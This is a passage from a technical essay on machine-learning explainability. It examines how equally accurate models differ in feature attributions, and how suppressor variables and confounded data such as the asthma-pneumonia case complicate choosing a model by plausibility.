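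Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as everything about a house's location, or by statistical dependence. Aas and colleagues grouped the mortgage data by dependence, using a clustering procedure that sorted 28 account features into 12 groups. They found no single correct grouping method, so a selector should choose the groups in advance too. Grouping by dependence alone is risky because it can put a suppressor variable, which helps only by cancelling noise in another feature, into the same group as the feature it corrects.

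Grouping correlated features removes the dispute over value functions within the group, because its members no longer receive separate attributions. This is reasonable when the expert would accept either feature, as with two sound instruments, but it defeats the purpose when one is legitimate and the other is a shortcut. In the horse photographs, the animal and the copyright tag tended to occur together, so a procedure that grouped features by correlation could have combined them, and both classifiers would then have looked equally sensible.

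## How far equally accurate models disagree

Selecting a model by its attributions requires candidates whose attributions differ. The attributions of the three clinic models differ about as much as three models' can, but these models use only two features, which have a correlation of 0.99 with each other. On real data, researchers have found that the attributions of equally accurate models agree anywhere from very little to almost perfectly. Some of that variation comes from how loosely the researchers defined equal accuracy.

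### Models of different kinds

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares five models on 24 public datasets with 4 to 856 features each. Three of the models, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, are implementations of gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The fourth is a random forest, which averages trees grown independently. The fifth, logistic regression, is the only linear model.

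On each dataset the author trained all five models with default settings and three random seeds, then kept only the test cases on which all five predicted the same class. That left 68.3% of the cases on average. For each remaining case, the author computed the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $d_j$ is the difference between feature $j$'s ranks in the two models. The correlation is 1 when the orders match, about 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. Five models form ten pairs, so the study's 93,510 comparisons come from 9,351 predictions.

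The correlation fell below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The share of comparisons below 0.5 varied widely by dataset. It was 12.3% for a banknote dataset with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856.

A further experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

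| Pair | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The paper attributes the gap between kinds of model to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, whatever values the other features take. A tree model can give work experience more credit when education is high. If the outcome depends on education multiplied by experience, a linear model has to approximate the product, and it may spread the credit over both features and anything correlated with them. Interactions do not explain the neural network results, in which two networks of the same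 kind disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree model. The author calls this a limitation of the theory.

The Adult dataset consists of census records labelled by whether income exceeds $50,000. The author took 200 people from it for whom XGBoost and logistic regression made the same prediction. For 99.5% of them, at least one of the top three features differed between the models. XGBoost mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on years of education, sex and age. An auditor who thinks that sex should play no part would prefer XGBoost, even though it may have used much of the same information through the relationship column, which records whether someone is a husband or a wife. A network that Frye and colleagues trained not to depend on sex also used much of this information indirectly.

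### How close the ties were

These models count as equally accurate only if the margin is generous. Mean test accuracy was 0.827 for XGBoost and 0.792 for logistic regression, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. The four tree models were within one point of each other, so with a one-point margin the relevant average correlation is 0.676 rather than 0.415.

Agreement on a class is also much weaker than agreement on a score. Two models that put a person's chance of a high income at 51% and 99% predict the same class, but we shouldn't expect their explanations to match. The paper defines two models as prediction-equivalent if they agree on every case in the dataset, but the five models in the experiment disagreed on almost a third of the test cases.

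The paper offers a theorem that the gap between tree and linear models persists with any amount of data if the true relationship contains an interaction. But the interaction also undermines the tie in accuracy, because a linear model cannot represent it. With enough data, a tree model will estimate the probabilities better, and for a small enough margin $\epsilon$ the linear model will drop out of the set of good models.

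The author regards another experiment as the central result. On 20 datasets with fixed training and test sets, XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset. The author concludes that training variance explains none of the disagreement. More likely, changing the seed had no effect because XGBoost's default settings use every row and every feature for each tree. If so, the experiment compared identical XGBoost models and does not show how much retraining can matter.

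Some of the gap may also come from using different SHAP algorithms. The study used Tree SHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, and the two need not estimate the same quantity. When the author applied LIME to all the models on five of the datasets, the mean correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree and linear models, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The paper's explanation is that LIME approximates every model with a linear one, which makes the models look more alike. That could be right, but one would then expect the tree models to look more alike too, and they did not.

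The paper also contains an arithmetical slip. For one defendant in COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, it lists the main feature weights under XGBoost and logistic regression and reports their rank correlation as 0.30. The correlation calculated from those weights is 0.6 to 0.7, depending on how one treats features missing from one of the lists. That is too high to count as substantial disagreement under the paper's own threshold, although the top feature does change from prior convictions to age.

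The disagreement remains after these corrections. Even the four tree models, whose accuracies were close, ranked features quite differently in many cases. The study did not compare the attributions with domain knowledge. Someone choosing among several kinds of model will often find that their attributions differ, but the study gives no reason to think that the more plausible ones belong to the better model.

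### Retraining one kind of model

Hinns, Fan and colleagues (2021) proposed an early test for underspecification, in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, in *An Initial Study of Machine Learning Underspecification Using Feature Attribution Explainable AI Algorithms*. They expected a wide range of explanations among equally accurate models to reveal it. They measured that range by correlating the models' SHAP values in a case study on the transmission of COVID-19.

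Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings and different seeds to predict default among 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. They do not specify what the seed changed, but the probability that a model ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter varied from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked 79 features by total absolute SHAP value in each model. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.9775.

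Although this figure is high, features in the middle of the ranking moved a lot between models. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A column marking an eight-month payment delay as of April came last in all 100, which is unsurprising because it applied to only two accounts. But a column marking the use of revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The model can use similar columns for other months instead, since someone who used revolving credit in August probably did so in July too. If a bank wanted the August column to matter, the choice of seed could determine whether it did, with almost no difference in accuracy.

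Retraining can have far larger effects. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, repeated a common workflow 50 times on one fixed split of a breast cancer dataset. Each time they trained 30 XGBoost models with different settings, kept the one with the best validation score and ranked its features by mean absolute SHAP value. The rankings from different repetitions had a mean correlation of 0.376. The dataset has 30 features, and 21 pairs of them have correlations above 0.9 in absolute value, because radius, perimeter and area all measure the size of the same cell nuclei. Choosing the best of 200 models instead of 30 did not make the rankings more consistent (mean correlation 0.339). When many candidates have almost the same validation score, the choice between them is more or less random, and the feature ranking depends on which one is chosen.

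### How gradient boosting divides credit

Gradient boosting starts from a constant prediction and fits a small tree to the errors. It adds the tree's output, multiplied by a fraction $\eta$ called the learning rate, to the prediction, then fits the next tree to the remaining errors. Within each tree, the algorithm chooses the split that reduces the error most. If two features carry nearly the same information, their best splits are almost equally good, and small differences in the sample or the random seed determine which feature the tree uses. The predictions are much the same either way, but the SHAP credit goes to the feature that the tree used.

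Caraker and colleagues think that these accidents compound over hundreds of trees, an effect they call first-mover bias. Independent accidents would largely cancel. Once a tree has used feature $A$, the remaining errors contain less of the information that $A$ shares with its correlated partner $B$, so both features become less useful. They hypothesize that $A$ keeps a slight advantage, so later trees choose it more often and credit accumulates on whichever feature happened to be used first.

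Their algebra does not establish the effect. They replace the trees with linear steps, each of which fits the remaining error on one feature. Let $A$ and $B$ have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let the target be $y = A + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of both. After one step on $A$, the error is $(1-\eta)A + \varepsilon$, and the gains from using each feature next are

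$$\text{Gain}(A) = (1-\eta)^2, \qquad \text{Gain}(B) = \rho^2(1-\eta)^2$$

Feature $A$ is ahead by a factor of $1/\rho^2$, or 1.23 when $\rho = 0.9$. It was ahead by the same factor before the first step, because the target depends on $A$ alone. In this calculation, boosting selects $A$ because it is the better feature, and being selected first gives it no extra advantage.

When both features matter equally, the linear version even corrects an initial imbalance between them. In the clinic example, each reading has a covariance of 1.99 with the target. If the algorithm uses a learning rate of 0.1 and happens to start with $X_1$, the model after one step is $0.199x_1$, and the remaining error has a covariance of 1.791 with $X_1$ and 1.793 with $X_2$. The next step therefore uses $X_2$, and the two readings alternate until they have roughly equal weights. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this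 alternation but suggest that real boosting breaks it because trees split at thresholds, the first split in a tree affects which features are useful further down, and many implementations give each tree only a random subset of the features.

The evidence for first-mover bias is therefore experimental. In the most direct experiment, five features had correlations of 0.9 and equal true importance. The top feature's share of the group's credit rose steadily as a single boosted model grew. The share stayed flat when Caraker and colleagues instead averaged the attributions of several independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

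They also measured how well feature rankings agreed across 50 repetitions of each method. The synthetic data had 50 features in ten groups of five, with correlation $\rho$ within each group, and was generated anew for each repetition. On the real datasets, only the training changed between repetitions.

| Data | Best of 30 models | One model, about 15,000 trees | Average over 30 seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
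| Synthetic, linear, $\rho = 0$ | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Synthetic, linear, $\rho = 0.95$ | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear, $\rho = 0.95$ | 0.801 | 0.755 | 0.859 | 0.884 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | not reported | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | not reported | 0.977 | 0.978 |

The very large model had the least stable rankings wherever they tested it, as the hypothesis predicts. But on the linear synthetic data, it was the least stable even when the features were uncorrelated and going first should have brought no advantage. It also predicted worse there, with a root mean square error of 0.733 against 0.613 for the best of 30 at $\rho = 0.9$, so overfitting probably explains part of the instability. The superconductor data provide a fairer test because the errors were close (9.36 and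 9.22), and the large model's rankings were still much less stable. Adding trees to a single model evidently does not settle which feature deserves the credit.

### Averaging instead of choosing

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, shown in the table's last column. It trains 200 XGBoost models with random settings, keeps those with validation scores close to the best, selects up to 30 that rely on different features, and averages their SHAP values case by case. If one model relies on radius and another on perimeter, the average gives weight to both. Retraining one configuration with 30 seeds and averaging the SHAP values did about as well on the linear synthetic data, which suggests that the benefit comes mostly from training the models independently. DASH did better on the breast cancer, superconductor and strongly correlated nonlinear data.

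An alternative to selecting one good model is to average several, averaging out the choice between them as noise. Whether this is better depends on what the expert knows. The average of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ is $x_1 + x_2$, which predicts slightly better than either on the original clinic data but worse than $2x_1$ if the second instrument breaks. An expert who knows that this instrument is unreliable would therefore do better to select $2x_1$.

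Caraker and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the target depended on only one feature and a second feature was correlated with that one. At a correlation of 0.9, the best single model gave the irrelevant feature 6.8% of the credit, and their method, DASH, gave it 8.9%. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%. Their main measure of accuracy does not penalise this, because it treats an equal split of credit within each correlated group as correct. They acknowledge that this favours DASH.

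By the additivity axiom, averaging the marginal Shapley values of several models gives the Shapley values of the model that averages their outputs, provided they all use the same background data. The consensus attributions are therefore faithful to that averaged model. Caraker and colleagues imagine a bank that deploys one XGBoost model and runs DASH offline to check its rankings. This is a reasonable check, but if the bank gave a rejected applicant the consensus reasons, it would be describing a model that had not made the decision.

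### Ranges and partial orders

An average also conceals how far the good models differed. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report the full range instead. They measure a model's reliance on feature $j$ by permutation importance, expressed as a ratio of losses:

$$MR_j(f) = \frac{L_j^{\text{shuffled}}(f)}{L(f)}$$

A value of 1 means that shuffling does no harm. Model class reliance is the interval between the lowest and highest values over the set of good models:

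$$MCR_j(\epsilon) = \Big[\min_{f \in R(\epsilon)} MR_j(f),\ \max_{f \in R(\epsilon)} MR_j(f)\Big]$$

In the clinic example, the reliance on the first reading is 1.0 for $2x_2$, 3.0 for $x_1 + x_2$ and 8.8 for $2x_1$. It also ranges from about 1.0 to 8.8 across all linear models within 0.02 of the lowest error. If we shuffle both readings together, keeping each patient's pair intact, the reliance on the pair ranges only from 8.3 to 9.4. We can therefore learn from the data that the pair matters a great deal, but almost nothing about which reading matters.

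Finding the two ends of the interval is an optimisation problem that is hard for many classes of model. A few trained models show only part of the range, because ordinary training may never reach the ends that a deliberate search can find.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose reporting only the orderings on which all good models agree. Feature $j$ ranks above feature $k$ if $I_j(f) > I_k(f)$ for every $f$ in $R(\epsilon)$, and two features are incomparable if neither ranks above the other. The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. The partial order contains information that the ranges of importance do not. Suppose one good model gives two features importances of 3 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 4. The ranges overlap, but both models rank the first feature higher. A larger margin $\epsilon$ admits more models,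 so it can only remove orderings.

Plausibility can help select a model only on the pairs of features that the partial order leaves unranked, because those are the pairs on which good models disagree. If every good model ranks income above postcode, an expert who expects that order gains nothing by looking for a model that satisfies it. An expert who expects the reverse will find no good model that does, and must change the data, the class of model or the expectation. Laberge and colleagues would report unranked pairs as undecided, which is right if the question is what the data support, but someone selecting a model also wants to use outside knowledge.

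A study of electrospinning, which uses high voltage to draw fine fibres from a polymer solution, shows how little may remain in a partial order. In *Cross-Model Consistency of Feature Importance in Electrospinning*, Mahdian, Ender and Pardy (2026) trained 21 models on 96 experiments to predict fibre diameter from four settings. The concentration of the solution ranked first in every model. The mean ranks of the other three settings were 2.905 for flow rate, 3.000 for voltage and 3.095 for distance to the collector. If one of these three ranked above another in every model, their mean ranks would differ by at least one. No two differ by that much, so a partial order over all 21 models has concentration at the top and the other three settings unranked below it.

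Mahdian and colleagues too generously describe the mean rank correlation of 0.584 between models as moderate agreement. If two models agree on the top feature and order the other three at random, the expected sum of squared rank differences is 4, so the expected correlation is $1 - 6 \times 4/60 = 0.6$. Beyond the top feature, then, the models agreed no better than chance on average. However, the 21 models were not equally accurate. The tree ensembles explained up to about 90% of the variance and the linear models clearly less, so a partial order over only the most accurate models might rank more pairs.

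### Agreement among models as evidence

Concentration ranks first in all 21 electrospinning models, as expected from the physics. It determines how viscous the solution is and how much its polymer chains entangle, and both affect how far the jet stretches. This suggests, but does not prove, that when equally accurate models agree, their attributions describe the world and not just the models.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data. They then tested this idea on 81 simulated datasets, for which they knew the true process. The datasets differed in the number of features, the strength of the correlations, and the number of nonlinear terms and interactions. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, whose accuracies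 were within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of 20 in another.

Wang and colleagues measured explanation agreement as the average rank correlation between the ten models' SHAP rankings. They compared it with two kinds of success. Strength alignment is the correlation between a model's feature ranking and the ranking that SHAP gives for the true process. Direction alignment is how often a change in a feature moves its SHAP value the same way as it moves the true outcome. Across the 81 datasets, the correlations between agreement and success were:

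| Agreement between models | With strength alignment | With direction alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings | 0.792 | 0.326 |
| LIME rankings | 0.695 | 0.217 |
| Predictions, success measured with SHAP | 0.088 | 0.344 |
| Predictions, success measured with LIME | 0.023 | 0.131 |

Agreement on rankings is thus good evidence that a ranking is roughly right, but much weaker evidence that the directions are right, which matters for anyone who scores plausibility by expected signs. We can infer almost nothing about rankings from agreement in predictions. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging attributions over the ten models. This improved the directions for SHAP somewhat, but the explanations for some datasets were still badly misleading.

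The correlation of 0.792 can be explained by treating each model's ranking as the true ranking plus its own error. Small errors then leave the models close both to the truth and to each other. This explanation works only if the errors are independent, because an error that all the models share does not reduce their agreement. The simulated data contained no copyright tags or surgical ink, and the outcome came from a known function of the recorded features. Ten Fisher vector classifiers trained on the horse photographs might well all rely on the tag, and their agreement would then be very high. The reliability score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* averages the rank correlations between several models' explanations of one case. It has the same limitation, because it predicts what another model will show, and that model may share the error. When the score was above 0.7, a model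 left out of the calculation agreed with the others 89.2% of the time, against 34.1% when it was below 0.5.

Wang and colleagues' result also poses a problem for selection, because good models' rankings are more likely to match the true process when the models agree, and then there is little to choose between. When the models disagree, an expert's knowledge may add something that the data lack, or the expert may find a model to confirm almost any belief. Which of these happens depends on how reliable the expert's knowledge is, and neither the simulations nor the comparisons on real data tested that.

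Engineers often train a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow simulator, and several surrogates may imitate it equally well. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) propose using the consistency of the surrogates' explanations as a second filter after accuracy. For each case, their score sums the features' absolute SHAP values in ranked order, dividing the value at position $j$ by $\log_2(j+1)$ so that the top positions count most. It then compares the totals for two models, taking each in turn as the reference.

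The score is lenient. The usual definition takes the reference model's SHAP values in the order that the other model ranks the features. For a patient whose readings are both 1, the models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ have marginal attributions of (2, 0) and (0, 2). These do not overlap, but the score is still $1/\log_2 3 = 0.63$. If each model's values are instead ordered by its own ranking, which the printed formula seems to allow, the score is a perfect 1.

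Saves and colleagues present the filter as a way to ensure that the chosen surrogate reflects the true physics, but it only compares surrogates with each other. It would therefore reject a surrogate that was the only one to have learned the right mechanism. They acknowledge that the proper check would be to compute SHAP values on the simulator itself, and that this is impractical because each explanation needs thousands of runs. In their aircraft design example, 1,000 runs took about two days.

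A simulator allows a quicker test that most datasets do not. If two surrogates disagree about whether wing sweep or climb angle matters more for a particular design, an engineer can change each input in turn and rerun the simulator. Each run takes two to five minutes, and the result does not depend on what the surrogates have learned.

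## When an implausible attribution is correct

An expert who is right about a field can still misjudge a model. Accurate prediction may require a feature that has nothing to do with the target, or the model may learn a real pattern that contradicts medical knowledge. In both cases the attribution seems to show a fault, but it correctly describes a model that has learned its data well.

### A feature that only cancels noise

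Suppose one sensor records a signal together with some interference, and another records the interference alone. Let the signal $Z$ and the interference $D$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y = Z, \qquad X_1 = Z + D, \qquad X_2 = D$$

The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts $Y$ without error because the subtraction removes the interference. Yet $X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ and cannot predict it on its own. Without $X_2$, the best linear model is $x_1/2$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5 and explains half the variance. Statisticians call a feature like $X_2$ a suppressor variable.

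*Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* gives a hypothetical example from brain imaging. One measured connection equals a person's cognitive score minus their head motion, and another reflects only head motion, so adding the two recovers the score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical case. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's baseline differs between the sexes. A model that subtracts the baseline for each sex diagnoses the disease better than one that uses the marker alone. A clinician who sees sex among the influential features may wrongly conclude that sex affects the disease or that the model is untrustworthy.

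For $x_1 - x_2$, the marginal Shapley values are $x_1$ for the first feature and $-x_2$ for the second. Conditional values might seem likely to remove the credit, since $X_2$ alone says nothing about the target. They don't. The value function is 0 when no feature is known, $x_1/2$ when only the first is, 0 when only the second is, and $x_1 - x_2$ when both are. Therefore

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(x_1 - x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1\big] = \tfrac{1}{4}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$$

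and $\phi_1 = \tfrac{3}{4}x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$. The credit comes from the order in which $X_2$ arrives second. Once the first reading is known, the interference becomes informative, because a reading of 0 with interference of −1 means that the signal was 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes suppression and collider bias as two sides of the same coin. A collider is a common effect of two causes, here $X_1$, and knowing its value makes the independent causes dependent.

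In that case, with readings of 0 and −1, the marginal values are (0, 1) and the conditional values are (0.5, 0.5). The marginal explanation assigns all the attribution to a sensor that never detects the signal. Over many cases, $X_2$ receives 41% of the total absolute attribution with marginal values and 31% with conditional ones.

A selector whose plausibility score is the share of attribution on $X_1$ would give $x_1 - x_2$ a score of 0.59 or 0.69, and $x_1/2$ a score of 1. If the selector trades accuracy against plausibility, a large enough weight on plausibility makes it reject $x_1 - x_2$, the perfect model. A strict tie-breaking rule is safer, because $x_1/2$ is a good model only if the margin $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5.

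The two models have nearly the same test error when the interference is weak. If $D$ has variance $s^2$, the plausible model, which is the best linear model without $X_2$, has an error of $s^2/(1+s^2)$, or about 0.01 when $s^2 = 0.01$. But if the variance of the interference later rises to 1, that model's error rises to 0.98, while $x_1 - x_2$ remains exact.

An expert who knows what the second sensor does can avoid the mistake by scoring the two features as one group. Both models then get the full plausibility score, and the expert chooses between them by accuracy.

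### Weights, patterns and reliance

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that researchers were reading the weights of linear classifiers as maps of brain activity. In one of their examples, adding a channel with no information about the class raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. The optimal classifier gives this channel twice the weight of the informative one, partly because the uninformative channel varies much less. When each weight is multiplied by its channel's standard deviation, the informative channel has more than twice the weight of the other, so a ranking by mean absolute Shapley value would put the informative channel first.

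Another simulation used 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor in the upper left and upper right. Logistic regression could therefore use the upper right corner, which contained no signal, to cancel the distractor in the upper left. Its weights had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true signal pattern. A penalty on absolute weights raised this to 0.65 and a penalty on squared weights to 0.76, but large weights remained in the upper right corner. Even a sparse model can give weight to a suppressor like this corner, because predicting well may require it.

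Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing the weights $w$ with what they call an activation pattern. For a model with one output, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with that output:

$$a = \Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x, w^\top x)$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. For $x_1 - x_2$ the pattern is (1, 0), so the suppressor disappears. In the simulation, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the truth.

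Wilming and colleagues turned this design into a benchmark for explanation methods. They generated 100 datasets at each of five signal strengths, with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels per dataset, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each. They measured how well each method ranked pixels related to the class above pixels that were not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the strongest signal the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the median scores of LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers to the pixels, did moderately well, as did SHAP with an option that accounts for correlated features. Activation patterns and three related methods came close to 1.

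The benchmark counts a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, so it treats any importance assigned to a suppressor as an error. But the classifiers did use the pixels in the upper right corner, so a faithful attribution had to include them. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive formulas for a two-feature version and find that common faithfulness tests also assign importance to the suppressor. They regard this as a problem with the tests, but the result is correct for someone who wants to know what a model relies on.

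For the same reason, activation patterns are an odd tool for selecting models. The pattern of $x_1/2$ is (1, 0.5), because that model's output still contains interference. The method gives $X_2$ credit in the model that ignores it and none in the model that uses it. This happens to favour the better model, but it doesn't show which sensor must keep working. Patterns also barely distinguish models with similar predictions. In the clinic example with two nearly identical readings, the covariances for $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ all lie between 1.98 and 2.

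*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method takes a local linear model, such as LIME's, and regresses the features on that model's output using nearby training data. In the paper's example, there are two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a noise term $d$. The features are $s_1 + d$, $s_2 - d$ and $d$, and the class depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. Ordinary local methods attribute importance to the third feature, and PatternLocal reduces that attribution to almost zero.

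Their derivation uses the covariances of the whole population. In a small neighbourhood, weighting the data by distance makes the features nearly uncorrelated, and the suppressor regains its original weight. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to preserve the correlation that reveals the suppressor. The example also shows a weakness in judging features one at a time. None of the three features is associated with the class on its own, so an expert who dismissed every such feature would dismiss all three.

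### Attributions that look the same for a shortcut and a suppressor

Someone selecting a model would want attributions to distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, because the two call for different responses. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions do this, using photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In a confounded dataset, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so that it helped to identify the class. In a balanced dataset, half of each class had the watermark, so a network could at most use it to correct for its effect on the image of the animal underneath. A third dataset had no watermarks.

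Each number below is the probability, in percent, that a network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other.

| Training data | Confounded test images | Balanced test images | Images without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded network clearly used the watermark as a shortcut, because it performed much worse when the association disappeared. The attributions hardly reflected this reliance. Across five methods, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance, whichever data the network had been trained on. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained at most 3% of the variation in that ratio. The methods gave the watermark high importance even for networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues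 conclude that the methods mostly respond to visually prominent parts of the image. When they reversed the numerical coding of brightness, three of the methods mostly gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although accuracy was essentially unchanged.

They took absolute values before comparing the maps, so the comparison ignores whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat". Signed attributions might separate the networks better. The criticism also doesn't apply to the horse classifiers, because removing and pasting the copyright tag changed the Fisher vector classifier's predictions. But a selector who saw only a bright watermark in an attribution map could not tell whether the network exploited it, compensated for it or had been trained without it. The first two networks' scores on a balanced test set differ by almost ten points.

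### When the noise relation changes

One can reply that the expert is right to distrust $x_1 - x_2$ after all, because it works only as long as both sensors pick up the same interference in the same proportion. If that changes, subtracting $X_2$ adds noise. The reply is correct, but the model without the suppressor also depends on the noise, as the mean squared errors show:

| Change in use | $x_1 - x_2$ | $x_1/2$ |
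|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Variance of the interference rises from 1 to 4 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Interference reaches the first sensor at half strength | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Interference no longer reaches the first sensor | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Second sensor always returns 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second sensor records unrelated noise | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Predicting 0 every time would give an error of 1, and both models can do worse than that. If the first reading becomes $Z + kD$, the model with the suppressor remains better for any $k$ between about 0.45 and 2.2. It tolerates a considerable change in the noise relation, but not a failure of the second sensor.

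The choice of model therefore depends on the equipment. If the interference comes from a power line that affects both sensors, its strength may vary while the proportion stays fixed, and the suppressor model is the safer choice. If technicians often replace or move the second sensor, the simpler model may be better despite its larger test error. The expert's knowledge of how the noise arises helps with this choice, but knowing that $X_2$ has no connection with the target does not, because that is true in every row of the table.

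### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One system, which learned readable rules, associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

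A model trained on these records predicts the risk of death given the care that patients received. If $x$ is what the hospital knows on arrival and $t$ is the treatment, the records give

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(\text{death} \mid x, t)\,P(t \mid x)$$

Suppose 95% of asthma patients receive intensive care, and their risk of death is 5% with it and 25% without it. Their recorded risk is then 6%, which could be lower than everyone else's, say 11%. If a hospital sends these patients home because of the low figure, it changes $P(t \mid x)$, the probability of treatment given the patient's features, and exposes them to the 25% risk. The prediction is therefore accurate only as long as nobody uses it for triage.

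The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, such as by removing the feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could change that weight to zero or make it positive.

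Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, using a model that is more flexible but still readable. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $g$ converts the probability of death into log odds. The model had a 0.858 probability of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. This model too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The asthma effect is a separate term, so a doctor can see it. The authors suggest deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

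These repairs can lead to different decisions. If a patient's log odds are −2.2 before the asthma term and the learned term is −0.3, the predicted risk is 7.6%. Deleting the term raises it to 10.0%, and redrawing it as +0.5 raises it to 15.4%. A hospital that admits patients above 12% would therefore admit this patient only if the term is redrawn. Test records cannot show which repair is right, because they reflect the same treatment as the training records, and an unrepaired model may well score higher on them. Collecting records unaffected by that treatment would mean withholding care from some patients, which would be unethical.

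Choosing another model by its attributions would not reliably substitute for repairing this one. Someone might find an equally accurate model that attributes nothing to asthma, but wheezing and chronic lung disease are also among the 46 features and could carry part of the same information. The readable model did associate chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before editing those terms.

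### Keeping one model and repairing the other

Both $x_1 - x_2$ and the pneumonia model get low marks from a plausibility score, and in both cases the score reflects something the model really does. The difference lies in how the model's use compares with the conditions that produced its data:

| | Interference sensor | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Association with the target by itself | None | Lower recorded risk |
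| Why it helps prediction | It removes noise from another feature | It stands in for treatment the features omit |
| What would make it misleading | The sensors no longer share the noise | Doctors use the prediction to decide on treatment |
| Response | Keep the model and monitor the sensor | Repair the model before using it for triage |

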